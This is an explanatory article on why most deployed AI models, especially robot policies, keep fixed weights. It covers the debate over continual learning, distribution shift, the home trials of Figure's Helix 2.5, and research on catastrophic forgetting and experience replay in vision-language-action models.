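# AI systems that do not learn after deployment: limits in robotics and real-world decisions, and consequences for safety

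## What stays fixed in a deployed model and what can change

Most AI models stop learning before anyone uses them. A developer trains a model, tests it, then deploys copies that stay the same until a newer version replaces them. This is true of the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, much of the software that scores loan applications, and most of the neural networks that drive robots. Unlike people, these models don't learn from what they do, which puts them at a disadvantage when their surroundings change. However, it also means that the model doesn't change while testers are examining it.

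### One robot, from training to the next release

The behaviour of a household robot that clears tables and folds laundry can come from a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The function takes in data from the robot's cameras and joint sensors, and its output controls the motors. Roboticists call a rule for turning observations into actions a policy. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the cups in the dishwasher") and outputs movements.

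At the start of training, the weights are typically random, and the arm would flail. So the developer collects examples, often by having people steer robot arms by remote control through the same chores in many different homes. A training algorithm compares the network's output with what the human operator did and shifts each weight slightly to narrow the gap, repeating this many times. Then the developer stops training, saves the weights, and gives the copy to testers, who run it in trial kitchens and count the broken plates. If the count is low enough, the company installs that copy on every robot it sells.

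That version is a release. A robot running it may fold ten thousand shirts, but it uses the same weights for the last shirt as for the first. Meanwhile, the company collects recordings of failures, trains new weights, tests them, and distributes them as the next release.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the same sequence for language models (train, freeze, evaluate, deploy) and notes that the freezing step is easy to overlook. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant trained in January. The assistant has no information about software libraries released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a customer's code even after the customer has corrected it a hundred times. The developer eventually updates the assistant, but never while customers are using it.

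### Three layers of change

"Static", "frozen" and "fixed" refer to a deployed model's weights, which stay constant between releases. The robot's behaviour can still vary a good deal during that time because it also depends on the context, meaning everything the network has as input at that moment, which can change many times a second. In symbols, the robot draws its next action *a* from a distribution π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *c*), where θ stands for the weights and *c* for the context.

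Within a single task, the changes are in the context and in the activations, the intermediate values that the network computes again for each new input. If someone moves a cup while the robot is reaching for it, the next camera image differs, so the activations differ and the arm goes somewhere else. Language models show a richer form of this, called in-context learning. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in a July 2025 interview that a model absorbs information over a conversation and responds to it, although its weights may not change (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). The model loses what it learned this way when the session ends. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which patients can no longer form new memories.

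A system can carry information from one task to the next if its developer gives it persistent memory, meaning records that are stored outside the network and later fed back into the context. The household robot might store a note that this family keeps its glasses on the left-hand shelf. Chatbots that seem to remember their users work this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from January 2026, explains that Claude's memories of a user sit in a separate database, which the model can consult much like an attached file. The article compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form memories and tattoos clues on his skin. An operator who finds a harmful note can delete it, whereas nobody has a reliable way to remove a single harmful lesson from a set of weights, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out.

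The weights themselves change only from one release to the next, and a change there can reach everything the robot does.

A fixed model can behave differently from one day to the next. The room may be darker, the model's notes may have grown, or the operator may have reworded the standing instructions or altered the software around the network. Many policies also output probabilities and draw an action at random from them, so identical inputs can lead to different movements. Sometimes the company has replaced the model with a new release without saying so, and developers of language models disclose little about how often they do this.

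### Two meanings of continual learning

In everyday use among AI researchers, a system learns continually if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. This excludes in-context learning, which does not persist, and new releases, because the learning behind them took place in the developer's data centre. Persistent memory fits the definition, and some researchers do count it. An older, narrower usage reserves the term for lasting changes to the weights that are made from what the system encounters in use and that leave its earlier skills intact. The requirement to keep earlier skills is included because networks trained on new material tend to lose what they could do before, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Without a qualifier, "continual learning" means this narrower, weight-changing kind.

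There is no sharp line between a model that stays fixed after deployment and one that keeps learning. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, has trained its Composer model on customers' sessions and shipped new weights as often as every five hours. It is partly a matter of taste whether to call that continual learning or a rapid series of releases. For safety, it is more useful to know whether anyone tests each new set of weights before customers get it.

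Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement learning problem as continual if the best agents never stop learning. In the standard picture, by contrast, learning has an end point, and an agent that has mastered the board game Go has nothing more to learn.

Making "never stop" precise takes a few steps. An agent is a function λ that takes a history *h*, everything the agent has done and observed so far, and returns a probability for each possible action. Choose a set of simpler agents, called a basis. For a neural network, each member of the basis could be the network with one particular setting of its weights. A learning rule σ selects a member of the basis after every new experience, and the agent then acts as that member would:

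λ(*h*) = σ(*h*)(*h*)

Gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, is one such rule. Either there is some possible history after which the agent behaves like a single member of the basis forever, or there is no such history and the agent keeps switching. The problem is continual if all the best-performing agents available to the designer keep switching.

If the basis is a set of weight settings, the household robot settled on one member the day its developer froze its weights. But Abel and colleagues also prove that infinitely many bases fit any given agent, and whether the agent counts as learning can depend on which one the analyst picks. If the basis instead consists of policies that react only to the current camera image, the same robot, with the same frozen weights and a growing file of notes, switches to another member whenever a new note changes its responses. Whether memory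 counts as learning therefore depends on what one chooses to regard as the thing that learns.

One definition also describes a system and the other a problem, so a company can use a fixed model on a continual problem. Housework is a continual problem only if no fixed policy could cope with every home just by reading its context. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think the real world generally poses continual problems. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis" as the claim that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations need constant updating. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents on that principle, so they have a stake in whether the hypothesis is right.

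Models need updating because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. The NYU Center for Data Science's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) gives the example of a robot that practices for millions of steps in one environment and then encounters different lighting, an object that weighs less than expected, or a familiar task in a different room. Some shifts are present from the first day, because the training data did not include the buyer's kitchen. Others arrive later, when the family moves house or buys new dishes. A single shift might call for one update, but if the shifts never stop, the problem begins to look continual in the sense of Abel and colleagues.

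### Is the lack of continual learning a bottleneck?

People have openly disputed how much this matters since June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an essay on why he expected human-level AI later than many of his guests did. After spending more than a hundred hours building language-model tools for his show, Patel (2025) rated the models five out of ten at jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. A new employee might also start at five, but would then improve. The models improved within a session after he rewrote a paragraph or two for them, but lost that improvement when the session ended. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

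In his best-known argument, a student tries the saxophone once, fails, and leaves written advice for the next student, who has never played either. No matter how many students do this or how good their notes are, none of them will play well on the first try. The analogy is weaker than it seems because every student in it is a beginner. A released model has already practised in training, so it is more like someone who already plays and can use a note saying that the reed is stiff. How well notes can substitute for learning after deployment therefore depends on how much of what people learn on the job is adjustments of that sort, and how much is new skills.

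Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in November 2025. He told Patel that a human being lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He pictured a future superintelligence as a very bright, eager fifteen-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Transformer reported that he agreed with Patel, and he did agree that continual learning is important. But when he discussed what researchers do not yet know how to build, he said that "a lot hinges on understanding reliable generalization", meaning why people apply lessons to new situations so much better than models do. This is a different diagnosis from Patel's, because a model could in principle keep updating its weights and still generalize poorly.

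In the July 2025 interview, Amodei argued that models could still achieve a great deal without continual learning. Ten million Nobel-level biologists who could not absorb new information would be handicapped, he said, but they would still make a great many breakthroughs. He expected longer contexts to fill many of the gaps. He also thought continual learning might prove "not as difficult as it seems", just as reasoning had after researchers applied reinforcement learning to it. At the end of the year, his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026.

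Others thought the problem was badly framed. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in his newsletter Interconnects in August 2025 that Patel was describing "a systems problem rather than a learning problem", and that models would improve if they had good access to the user's records. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that people on the job mostly notice whether something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. He said models were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples per lesson, but that these were differences of degree and were shrinking.

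In February 2026, Amodei and Patel debated whether in-context learning can replace learning on the job. Amodei cited programming, where some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code and unfamiliarity with a company's codebase was not among the main complaints he saw about the firm's coding agent. Patel answered that programming is a special case because the codebase is a written memory of the work, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that if reading the codebase gives a model what a new hire takes six months to pick up, then in programming, at least, context does replace learning on the job. He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived version of human learning. He thought there was a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two, but held that "you get most of the way there without it". The same month, he told the columnist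 Ross Douthat that he doubted continual learning was strictly needed, and wondered whether doing without it might be one way to keep AI systems safe.

The evidence from programming favors Amodei. Fixed models with good access to files have taken over a large part of software work, which is evidence against any claim that AI will have little effect until models' weights change in use. Patel's narrower claim, that whole jobs need more than notes, has held up so far. In December 2025 he predicted that the labs would soon release something they called continual learning, that it would be real progress, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he repeated the saxophone argument and still described the ability as something to come. By that account, Douglas's forecast had not yet been met, with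 four months left. Amodei's forecast of a year or two runs until early 2028.

The research behind the optimism was also more modest than the excitement suggested. Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, gives a network some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that new learning interferes less with what the network already knows. The models built on it had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

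Nearly all of this argument has been about language models, and robots may well be a harder case. Shibhansh Dohare, another researcher, told Transformer that a robot can encounter vastly more kinds of situations than a system that handles only text. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls robotics an algorithms problem. He argues that people learn to operate today's robot arms by remote control with very little training, so the hardware is evidently good enough, but robots lack a person's ability to learn. Without that ability, companies send staff into a thousand homes to record how dishes are picked up. Patel may be too quick to dismiss the hardware. But the codebase argument doesn't help a robot much, because the right grip for a wet plate is harder to put in a note than the layout of a family's shelves.

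## How a fixed robot policy falls behind its surroundings

A household robot's training data show homes as they were when the developer recorded them. After release, the home, the robot's body and the family's wishes keep changing. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) identify four sources of such change and argue that deployed agents should keep learning because of them. Their argument is about reinforcement learning in what they call measurable deployment, where the world is too complex for the agent to master but a reward signal still measures its performance. Many household robots learn by imitating people instead, but the same four sources of change affect them.

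### Four sources of change

Some of the change comes from the agent's own actions. In the paper's formalism, an environment is a function *e* that takes the history so far and the agent's next action and returns probabilities for the next observation. Once a history *h* has happened, everything later continues from *h*, so the agent can never go back and try again. A robot that puts every clean pan in one drawer will eventually make the drawer too full to close, which the tidy human operators in its training data may never have done. People also adjust to the robot. A family that finds it picks up clothes may leave more of them on the floor.

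The dynamics, meaning how things respond to a given action, can also change. Behdin and colleagues mention an industrial arm that repeats a single task. Its surroundings look constant, but its joints wear and it slowly loses accuracy. In a home, the rubber on a gripper might wear smooth, so that after a few months the same squeeze no longer holds a glass. Some changes are periodic, like the dim light of winter evenings, while others follow no pattern.

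People can change the goal even if the room and the robot stay the same. In reinforcement learning, a reward function expresses what the designers want, and new regulations or priorities can change it after deployment. A family with a new baby may want bottles sterilised and no vacuuming during naps. A vision-language-action model takes written instructions, so the owner can sometimes just write the new request, provided the robot learned the necessary skills in training.

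The last source is novelty, meaning sequences of actions and observations that never came up in training. A new dishwasher with an unusual handle is a mild case. Behdin and colleagues are more worried about "black swans", rare and very harmful events that an agent may wrongly treat as impossible. A cat asleep in the laundry basket could be one for a robot whose recordings of baskets contain only laundry.

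A fixed policy may not match real conditions even on its first day of use. Developers train many robot policies in simulation, and simulators get friction, mass, lighting and motor delays slightly wrong. Policies trained only in simulation therefore often fail on the physical robot, even before its parts begin to wear.

### The big world argument

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis implies that no finite amount of training on examples collected before release would be enough to prepare a robot for all this. Behdin and colleagues build on that hypothesis.

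A network with a finite number of weights can represent only a limited set of policies. The world contains far more distinct situations than that, in part because it includes people, other machines and the robot itself. Whatever weights the developer chooses, different weights would do better in some situations. A larger network would help, but training has to end, and the developer may run out of data or computing time before finding the best policy the network could represent. If a reward signal keeps arriving during use, an agent that keeps learning can move towards what works in its current circumstances, while a fixed agent has to use one compromise policy in all circumstances. This makes the problem continual in the sense of Abel and colleagues, meaning that the best agents never stop learning.

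Constant adjustment can help even in a world that never changes. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 finding by Sutton and others that an agent that keeps tracking its recent experience can beat one that settles on a fixed solution, if its observations leave out something important. Suppose a robot cannot sense whether its wheels are on carpet or tile. A fixed motor setting will be mediocre on both, but a robot that keeps adjusting will suit whichever floor it has been on for the last few minutes, even though the house has not changed.

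The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much a fixed policy loses. For any fixed policy, some learner would do better, perhaps by a great deal and perhaps by too little to notice. An owner doesn't need the best possible laundry folding, and the paper notes in a footnote that designers can count an agent as settled if its performance stays within an acceptable range. The argument also doesn't show that today's learning algorithms would achieve that improvement.

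The need for a reward signal also excludes many robots. Behdin and colleagues concede that instruments in a factory can score whatever a Roomba does, but in a home "feedback is sporadic at best". A failing sensor could also give the robot a misleading signal to learn from. Their two commercial successes, Lyft's matching of drivers to riders and the code-completion tool Cursor Tab, are software services whose customers supply feedback all day.

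### The Rusting Pendulum

To show a fixed policy falling behind, Behdin and colleagues modified a standard test problem in which an agent must swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there. The agent observes the rod's position and its angular velocity *ω*, and applies a torque *A* at the hinge. Their version adds rust. At each time step the velocity changes as follows:

*ω*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *ω*<sub>*t*</sub> + [ (3*g*/2*l*) sin *θ*<sub>*t*</sub> + (3/*ml*²) *A*<sub>*t*</sub> − *b*<sub>*t*</sub>*ω*<sub>*t*</sub> ] Δ*t*

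Here *θ* is the angle from upright, *m* and *l* are the rod's mass and length, and *g* is gravity. Inside the brackets, the first term is the pull of gravity, the second is the push of the motor, and the third is damping, which opposes the rod's motion. In the ordinary pendulum *b* is zero, while in the rusting one it grows roughly with the square of time, plus random noise. The reward after each step is −(*θ*² + 0.1*ω*² + 0.001*A*²), so it is closest to zero when the rod is upright and still and the motor is barely working.

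The learner used Sarsa(λ), a long-established reinforcement learning algorithm that updates its estimate of each action's value after every step, and ran for 250,000 steps without a reset. The researchers saved a snapshot of its policy every 30,000 steps and ran these snapshots without further updates, much as a company runs one release until the next is ready.

On the ordinary pendulum, the later snapshots did as well as the learner. The best policy never changed, so once the agent had found it, more learning didn't help. On the rusting pendulum, the snapshots got worse as friction built up, while the learner stayed close to the best possible performance. The researchers repeated the experiment 30 times and saw the same trend.

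According to the equation, the motor has to supply an extra torque of (*ml*²/3)*b*<sub>*t*</sub>*ω*<sub>*t*</sub> to accelerate the rod as it would without rust. This extra torque grows with both the rust and the speed. But the agent does not observe *b*, so at a given position and speed, an old snapshot applies the torque that was right when the joint had less rust. The rod then loses more speed than it used to and may never reach the top. Regular snapshots don't solve this if the change is speeding up. With friction growing as the square of time, the joint gains fifteen times as much rust in the eighth interval of 30,000 steps as in the first, so a release schedule that was adequate early on becomes too slow.

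This is a toy problem designed to make the point. The learner receives an exact score after every step, and dropping the rod breaks nothing. The snapshots also have an avoidable handicap, because their input covers only the present moment. A fixed policy with the last few seconds of movement in its context could in principle infer from the rod's sluggishness how rusty the joint is, and push harder. Real robots already do something like this. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research group Epoch AI, mentions a controller from the company SkildAI that adjusts to jammed motors and missing limbs as it runs. So the experiment is good evidence that a policy that cannot detect a change will fall behind it, but weaker evidence that the weights have to change.

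### How small errors compound

A policy's errors can also compound within a single task. Most of today's manipulation skills come from imitating recordings of human operators, with hundreds of demonstrations per task, according to a roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Skilled operators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from them. If the robot grips a towel slightly too far from the corner, the towel hangs oddly, and the next camera image looks less like the training data. The policy is less reliable on such images, so a second, larger error becomes more likely.

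Even without that spiral, small error rates add up over a long task. If a robot has a 1% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%.

In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a limit on how much errors can compound when a policy imitates a human expert. Let *ε* be the policy's average chance per step of departing from what the expert would do, measured in the situations the expert would reach, and let *T* be the number of steps. If each step carries a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (ruined), the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *εT*². The bound grows with the square of *T* because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make a first error and leaves more steps for that error to affect.

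Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step (*ε* = 0.1%), and one mistake ruins everything from that step onward. The robot then loses about 5 steps on average in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many for twice the length. If it could recover at once from every mistake, it would lose an average of 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

The bound is a worst case, and a policy that can recover from mistakes does far better. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), from the Chinese robotics outlet 智东西, describes a humanoid that missed its grasp on the last object while tidying a room and recovered by trying again from another angle. Developers can train for this before release by letting the robot make mistakes and having a person demonstrate the correction. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon showed in 2011 that with this kind of training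 the loss can grow in proportion to *T* instead of its square. Compounding error therefore comes from how developers train a policy, not from freezing the weights, but freezing them leaves the fault in place until the next release.

If the context is the same on the second attempt at a task, a fixed policy has the same chance of success as on the first. Say a robot has a 10% chance of picking up a particular wet plate. Ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success, but its chance on the eleventh attempt is still 10%. A person would probably be better at it by then. If the policy always picks the same action for the same input, and that action fails, the robot will fail every time it gets that input.

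In practice, the conditions are seldom the same on each attempt. A failed grasp may nudge the plate, or the context may include a record of the last few seconds. These differences can help a retry succeed, as they may have done for the humanoid that changed its angle. But once someone clears the record and puts the plate back where it was, the robot's chance of success returns to 10%.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

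The largest recent test of a fixed policy in new places comes from Figure, which makes humanoid robots. On 17 September 2026 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, announced on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and was "doing tasks without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). The model, Helix 2.5, tidied toys in living rooms, folded towels and made beds.

According to Junghwan Park's account for Korean developers, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes and had kept the test toys, towels and bedding out of the data for the three tasks. It had trained the robot on the tasks themselves in other places. Each task had its own fixed set of weights, which Figure used in all 30 homes without adjustment.

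The scoring gave no partial credit. Depending on the task, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in the basket, fold and put away all four towels, or place both pillows and both top corners of the duvet and spread the duvet flat. If a person had to step in for safety, the trial counted as a failure. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. It made the bed in 67% of attempts, folded the towels in 62% and cleared the toys in 40%.

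For comparison, Figure trained a second policy with the same architecture and task data, but without first training it on Index, the company's large collection of recordings of people doing everyday things. That policy succeeded in 35 of 420 trials, which Figure gives as 9% in its text and 8% in its chart.

The toy results show how failures on individual objects compound. If each of the 14 toys had the same independent chance of reaching the basket, a 40% success rate for the whole room would imply about 94% per toy, and the comparison policy's 5% would imply about 81%. A moderate improvement per toy therefore makes clearing the whole room eight times as likely. To clear the room nine times out of ten, a robot would need to succeed with more than 99% of the toys.

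Rivière and Denain's review, which appeared in February, seven months before Helix 2.5, puts these numbers in perspective. They looked at individual tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and asked of each how reliable the best robot was and whether anyone had shown it working with new objects or in new places, which they call transfer. These are some of their findings on handling objects:

| Task | Success | Transfer |
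|---|---|---|
| Picking items and unloading boxes in warehouses | over 99% | many kinds of object, but in sites designed around the robot |
| Folding towels for commercial clients (DYNA Robotics) | 99% | uniform items |
| Sorting packages for an hour (Figure) | about 95% | none shown |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | one of its models folded 50 new items in a new home |
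| Precision and dexterity challenges, such as turning a key (Physical Intelligence) | about 52% on average | none shown for other locks |

The tasks differ in difficulty, so the table cannot show how much of each failure rate is due to unfamiliarity. Rivière and Denain still call transfer "the main bottleneck", because most demonstrations feature a robot that its makers tuned for one task in one setting. They advise readers not to assume transfer unless it has been demonstrated.

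Navigation is further along. Robots already deliver food and inspect underwater pipes commercially, since an error of ten centimetres while crossing a room does no harm. Among household jobs, the review rates only basic laundry folding and bedroom tidying as validated, even in the laboratory. Kitchens are harder, and adjusting to a new kitchen may be easier than handling the varying conditions within one. The review found no tests of how robots cope with a nearly full dishwasher rather than an empty one, or with dried food rather than fresh.

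### How much of this calls for further learning

Some tasks leave nothing more to learn. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a checkers program whose developers have provably solved the game, so more experience could not improve it. Few robots have tasks like this, but many come close enough for practical purposes. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot policies, observes that a robot can do very well despite generalizing weakly if it never leaves one building and its objects are always in known places. Rivière and Denain agree that some factories and warehouses can do without transfer to new settings because their owners can arrange the surroundings to suit the robot.

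Behdin and colleagues correctly reply that even a repetitive factory arm wears out, but maintenance, such as oiling a joint, and recalibration bring the arm back to the condition its policy was trained for. This may well be cheaper than a policy that adapts. Their checklist allows for this, since they recommend continual learning if a system still receives feedback in use, its performance drops without intervention, and periodic retraining is too costly, slow or ineffective. A warehouse arm that works more than 99% of the time and calls a person for the rest may never meet the second condition.

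Broader training before release is a more serious challenge to their view because it could also work in homes. Figure's *Introducing Index* calls generalization "a data problem" and says that contributors have uploaded more than 16 million videos of human activity. The jump from 9% to 56% supports that claim, because Figure changed only the earlier training. According to *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), by the technology outlet 爱范儿, Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data to match the success rate that its predecessor, Helix 02, had reached at a single site after Figure collected data there. Physical Intelligence had reported a similar result for its model π0.5. According to Rivière and Denain, after training on data from about 104 homes, π0.5 performed nearly as well as a version trained directly in the test homes, although it often failed on the first try.

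Figure's model had 237 complete successes in homes where Figure had gathered no data. The headline of a report by the outlet 极客公园, *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), attributes to Figure's peers the claim that the model does not really generalize at all, which is hard to reconcile with those results. A fairer criticism is that the test covered only three practised tasks in one region of California.

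Behdin and colleagues accept that broad training gives a robot a better start, but argue that the robot remains limited by what its training contained. The Helix 2.5 results can't settle this, because they come from an average of 14 trials per home. That is enough to show how a robot copes with an unfamiliar bedroom, but not with the same bedroom a year later. Broad training should help most with things that are new to the robot but common elsewhere, such as an unfamiliar duvet. It can cover wear in general, but not how one particular gripper will wear or an appliance that nobody has built yet.

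To handle changes of that kind, the fixed model depends on its context and on the next release. Behdin and colleagues describe performance under periodic retraining as a sawtooth that falls until someone retrains the model, jumps back up, and falls again. A fixed policy loses more when its surroundings change quickly relative to how often it gets new weights. Monthly releases would keep up with most new dishwashers, but a robot whose gripper started slipping on the second day would get no help from them until the month was over.

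## Why robots are not simply left to learn on the job

Training a robot on new experience can erase its old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A robot whose gripper starts to slip could in principle retrain itself overnight on recordings of the glasses it dropped, using the algorithm that originally set its weights, but it could lose other skills in the process. A robot in a home also rarely gets feedback on whether it did a job well, can break things while it experiments, and carries a much smaller computer than the ones used to train it.

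### How new training overwrites old skills

A neural network has no separate compartment for each skill. Folding a towel and hanging up a cup depend on largely the same weights. To train the network on a new task, the algorithm computes a gradient, which lists how much the error on the new examples would rise if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction:

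θ ← θ − *η* *g*<sub>new</sub>

Here θ stands for the weights, *g*<sub>new</sub> is the gradient for the new task, and the learning rate *η* sets the step size. To a first approximation, this step changes the error on an old task by −*η* *g*<sub>old</sub> · *g*<sub>new</sub>, where *g*<sub>old</sub> is the gradient for the old task. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the results. The step lowers both errors if the dot product is positive, but if it is negative, the robot gets better at the new task and worse at the old one. The update rule contains no term for the old task, so training continues even when the old task gets worse.

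Once a network has learned the old task well, *g*<sub>old</sub> is close to zero, and the damage comes from curvature instead. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, approximate it like this:

*L*<sub>old</sub>(θ + Δ) ≈ *L*<sub>old</sub>(θ) + ½ Δ<sup>T</sup>*F*Δ

*L*<sub>old</sub> is the error on the old tasks, Δ is the total change in the weights, and the matrix *F* measures how sensitive the old tasks are to changes in each direction. Changes in some directions barely increase the error. In a sensitive direction, the increase grows with the square of the distance, so ten equal steps in that direction add a hundred times as much error as one.

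Conflicts are worst where two tasks look alike but need different movements. *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2026) searches for these moments when choosing which old recordings to train on again. *Beyond Expert Replay* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of such a conflict. The researchers taught a physical arm to put an orange on a cutting board, then to move sliced starfruit to a plate, then to put an orange in a bowl. The arm succeeded at the first task in 90% of trials when it had learned only that task, but in 20% after it had learned all three. In 12 of the 20 final trials, it carried the orange towards the bowl although the instruction named the cutting board. This happened even though the researchers had mixed a few stored images from the earlier tasks into the later training.

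The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to keep the weights fixed, but then the robot learns nothing. Researchers call the ability to keep old skills stability and the ability to gain new ones plasticity, and methods that improve one often harm the other. In *Compatibility-Conditioned Policy Preservation for Continual Vision-Language-Action Learning*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) taught an arm five tasks in turn. One method they tried penalised the network when its responses differed from its earlier ones. This protected the old skills, but the method scored 20% for learning new tasks, compared with 82% for training without protection. For the same image and instruction, the network had to match both the human demonstration and the response it gave before training on the new task.

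### Ten tasks on a physical robot

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer. Let *c*<sub>*j*,*k*</sub> be the robot's score on task *j* after it has trained on tasks 1 to *k*. Then

BWT<sub>*k*</sub> = (1/(*k* − 1)) Σ<sub>*j*=1</sub><sup>*k*−1</sup> (*c*<sub>*j*,*k*</sub> − *c*<sub>*j*,*j*</sub>)

This measure is the average, across all earlier tasks, of the robot's current score minus its score just after it learned the task. If scores run from 0 to 100, a result of −100 would mean that the robot had mastered every earlier task and then lost all of them. A positive result means that later training improved the old skills.

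Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, measured this on a pair of robot arms with four cameras. They used π0.5, the Physical Intelligence model that had worked well in unfamiliar homes, and trained all of its roughly 2.7 billion weights. Five tasks needed one arm (stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel, pushing a box) and five needed both, such as folding a T-shirt or putting bread in a pot. People steered the arms through 500 demonstrations of each one-arm task and 300 of each two-arm task, 4,000 in all. Scores included partial credit. For example, hanging the cup had four stages, from grasping it to leaving it securely on the rack.

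| Training | One arm: final average | One arm: backward transfer | Two arms: final average | Two arms: backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | – | 88.0 | – |
| All five tasks together | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |
| One task after another | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| One after another, with replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |

After plain sequential training, the one-arm robot scored 20, 0, 20 and 32 on its first four tasks and 85 on the last. The first four scores average 18, so a backward transfer of −81 implies that they averaged 99 when the robot first learned those tasks. The robot had no difficulty learning, but it forgot much of what it had learned as it trained on new tasks. For example, it learned to hang a cup almost perfectly but could no longer do so after training on three more tasks.

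Experience replay, the method in the bottom row, mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. After the first task, Zhu and colleagues kept a random 20% of its demonstrations, or 100 whole recordings. They capped the store at that size, so it held 50 recordings from each task after the second and 25 from each after the fourth. At every training step, the algorithm drew a batch of old examples with 20% probability and a batch of new ones otherwise. Each later task took 5,000 steps instead of 4,000, so the robot still had about 4,000 steps on the new material.

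The store of recordings can be very small. With a tenth as many recordings, backward transfer was +0.25. With a hundredth, which left one recording of each old task, it was −8.95, compared with −81 without any replay. How often the algorithm used the store mattered more. Backward transfer was −21.1 when 5% of steps used old examples, −8.75 at 10% and +1.5 at 20%. At 50% it rose to +8.68, but the robot learned new tasks less well. This also shows a weakness of the measure, because scores cannot exceed 100 and the robot could gain 8.68 on average only if it averaged about 91 or less when it first learned those tasks.

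Replay even beat joint training, in which the network learns all the tasks at once, with the same number of steps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the tasks interfere with one another during joint training. On the one-arm tasks, most of the gap comes from pressing the button, where joint training scored 33 and replay scored 100. The two-arm result is more convincing because replay won on all five tasks. Replay's advantage may not be general, however. *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite on ten simulated tasks, with 89.6% success for joint training and 70.2% for replay.

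Zhu and colleagues then alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks until the robot had learned all ten. The settings that had worked earlier failed here, because training on a one-arm task taught the network to keep the other arm idle and damaged its two-arm skills. The researchers raised the share of replay steps to 30% and drew two-arm examples twice as often as one-arm ones. Average backward transfer was then −2.7. Replay worked, but only after people who could see which skills were failing adjusted it.

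### The units of movement

A robot can also lose old skills because of a detail outside the network. π0.5 outputs movements as numbers that mostly lie between −1 and 1, and software converts them into joint angles. During training, the software makes the reverse conversion, called action normalisation:

*ã* = 2(*a* − *q*<sub>0.01</sub>)/(*q*<sub>0.99</sub> − *q*<sub>0.01</sub>) − 1

Here *a* is the physical movement, and *q*<sub>0.01</sub> and *q*<sub>0.99</sub> are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that movement in a reference set of recordings. If a joint moves between −0.1 and 0.1 radians in the reference set, an output of 1 means 0.1 radians. If a later task has a range of −0.4 to 0.4 radians and the software switches to that range, the same output means 0.4 radians, and every old skill overshoots fourfold even though the weights have not changed.

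Zhu and colleagues got their good results by using the first task's range throughout. *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, changed the order of the tasks. With button pressing first, the average for the one-arm tasks fell from 97.2 to 45.7. With cola cans first, the two-arm average fell from 97.2 to 68.0. The robot was failing to learn the later tasks, because a range based on pressing a button is too narrow for folding a towel. It forgot very little, since backward transfer stayed near zero. The 97.2 in the original study therefore depended partly on a fortunate choice of first task.

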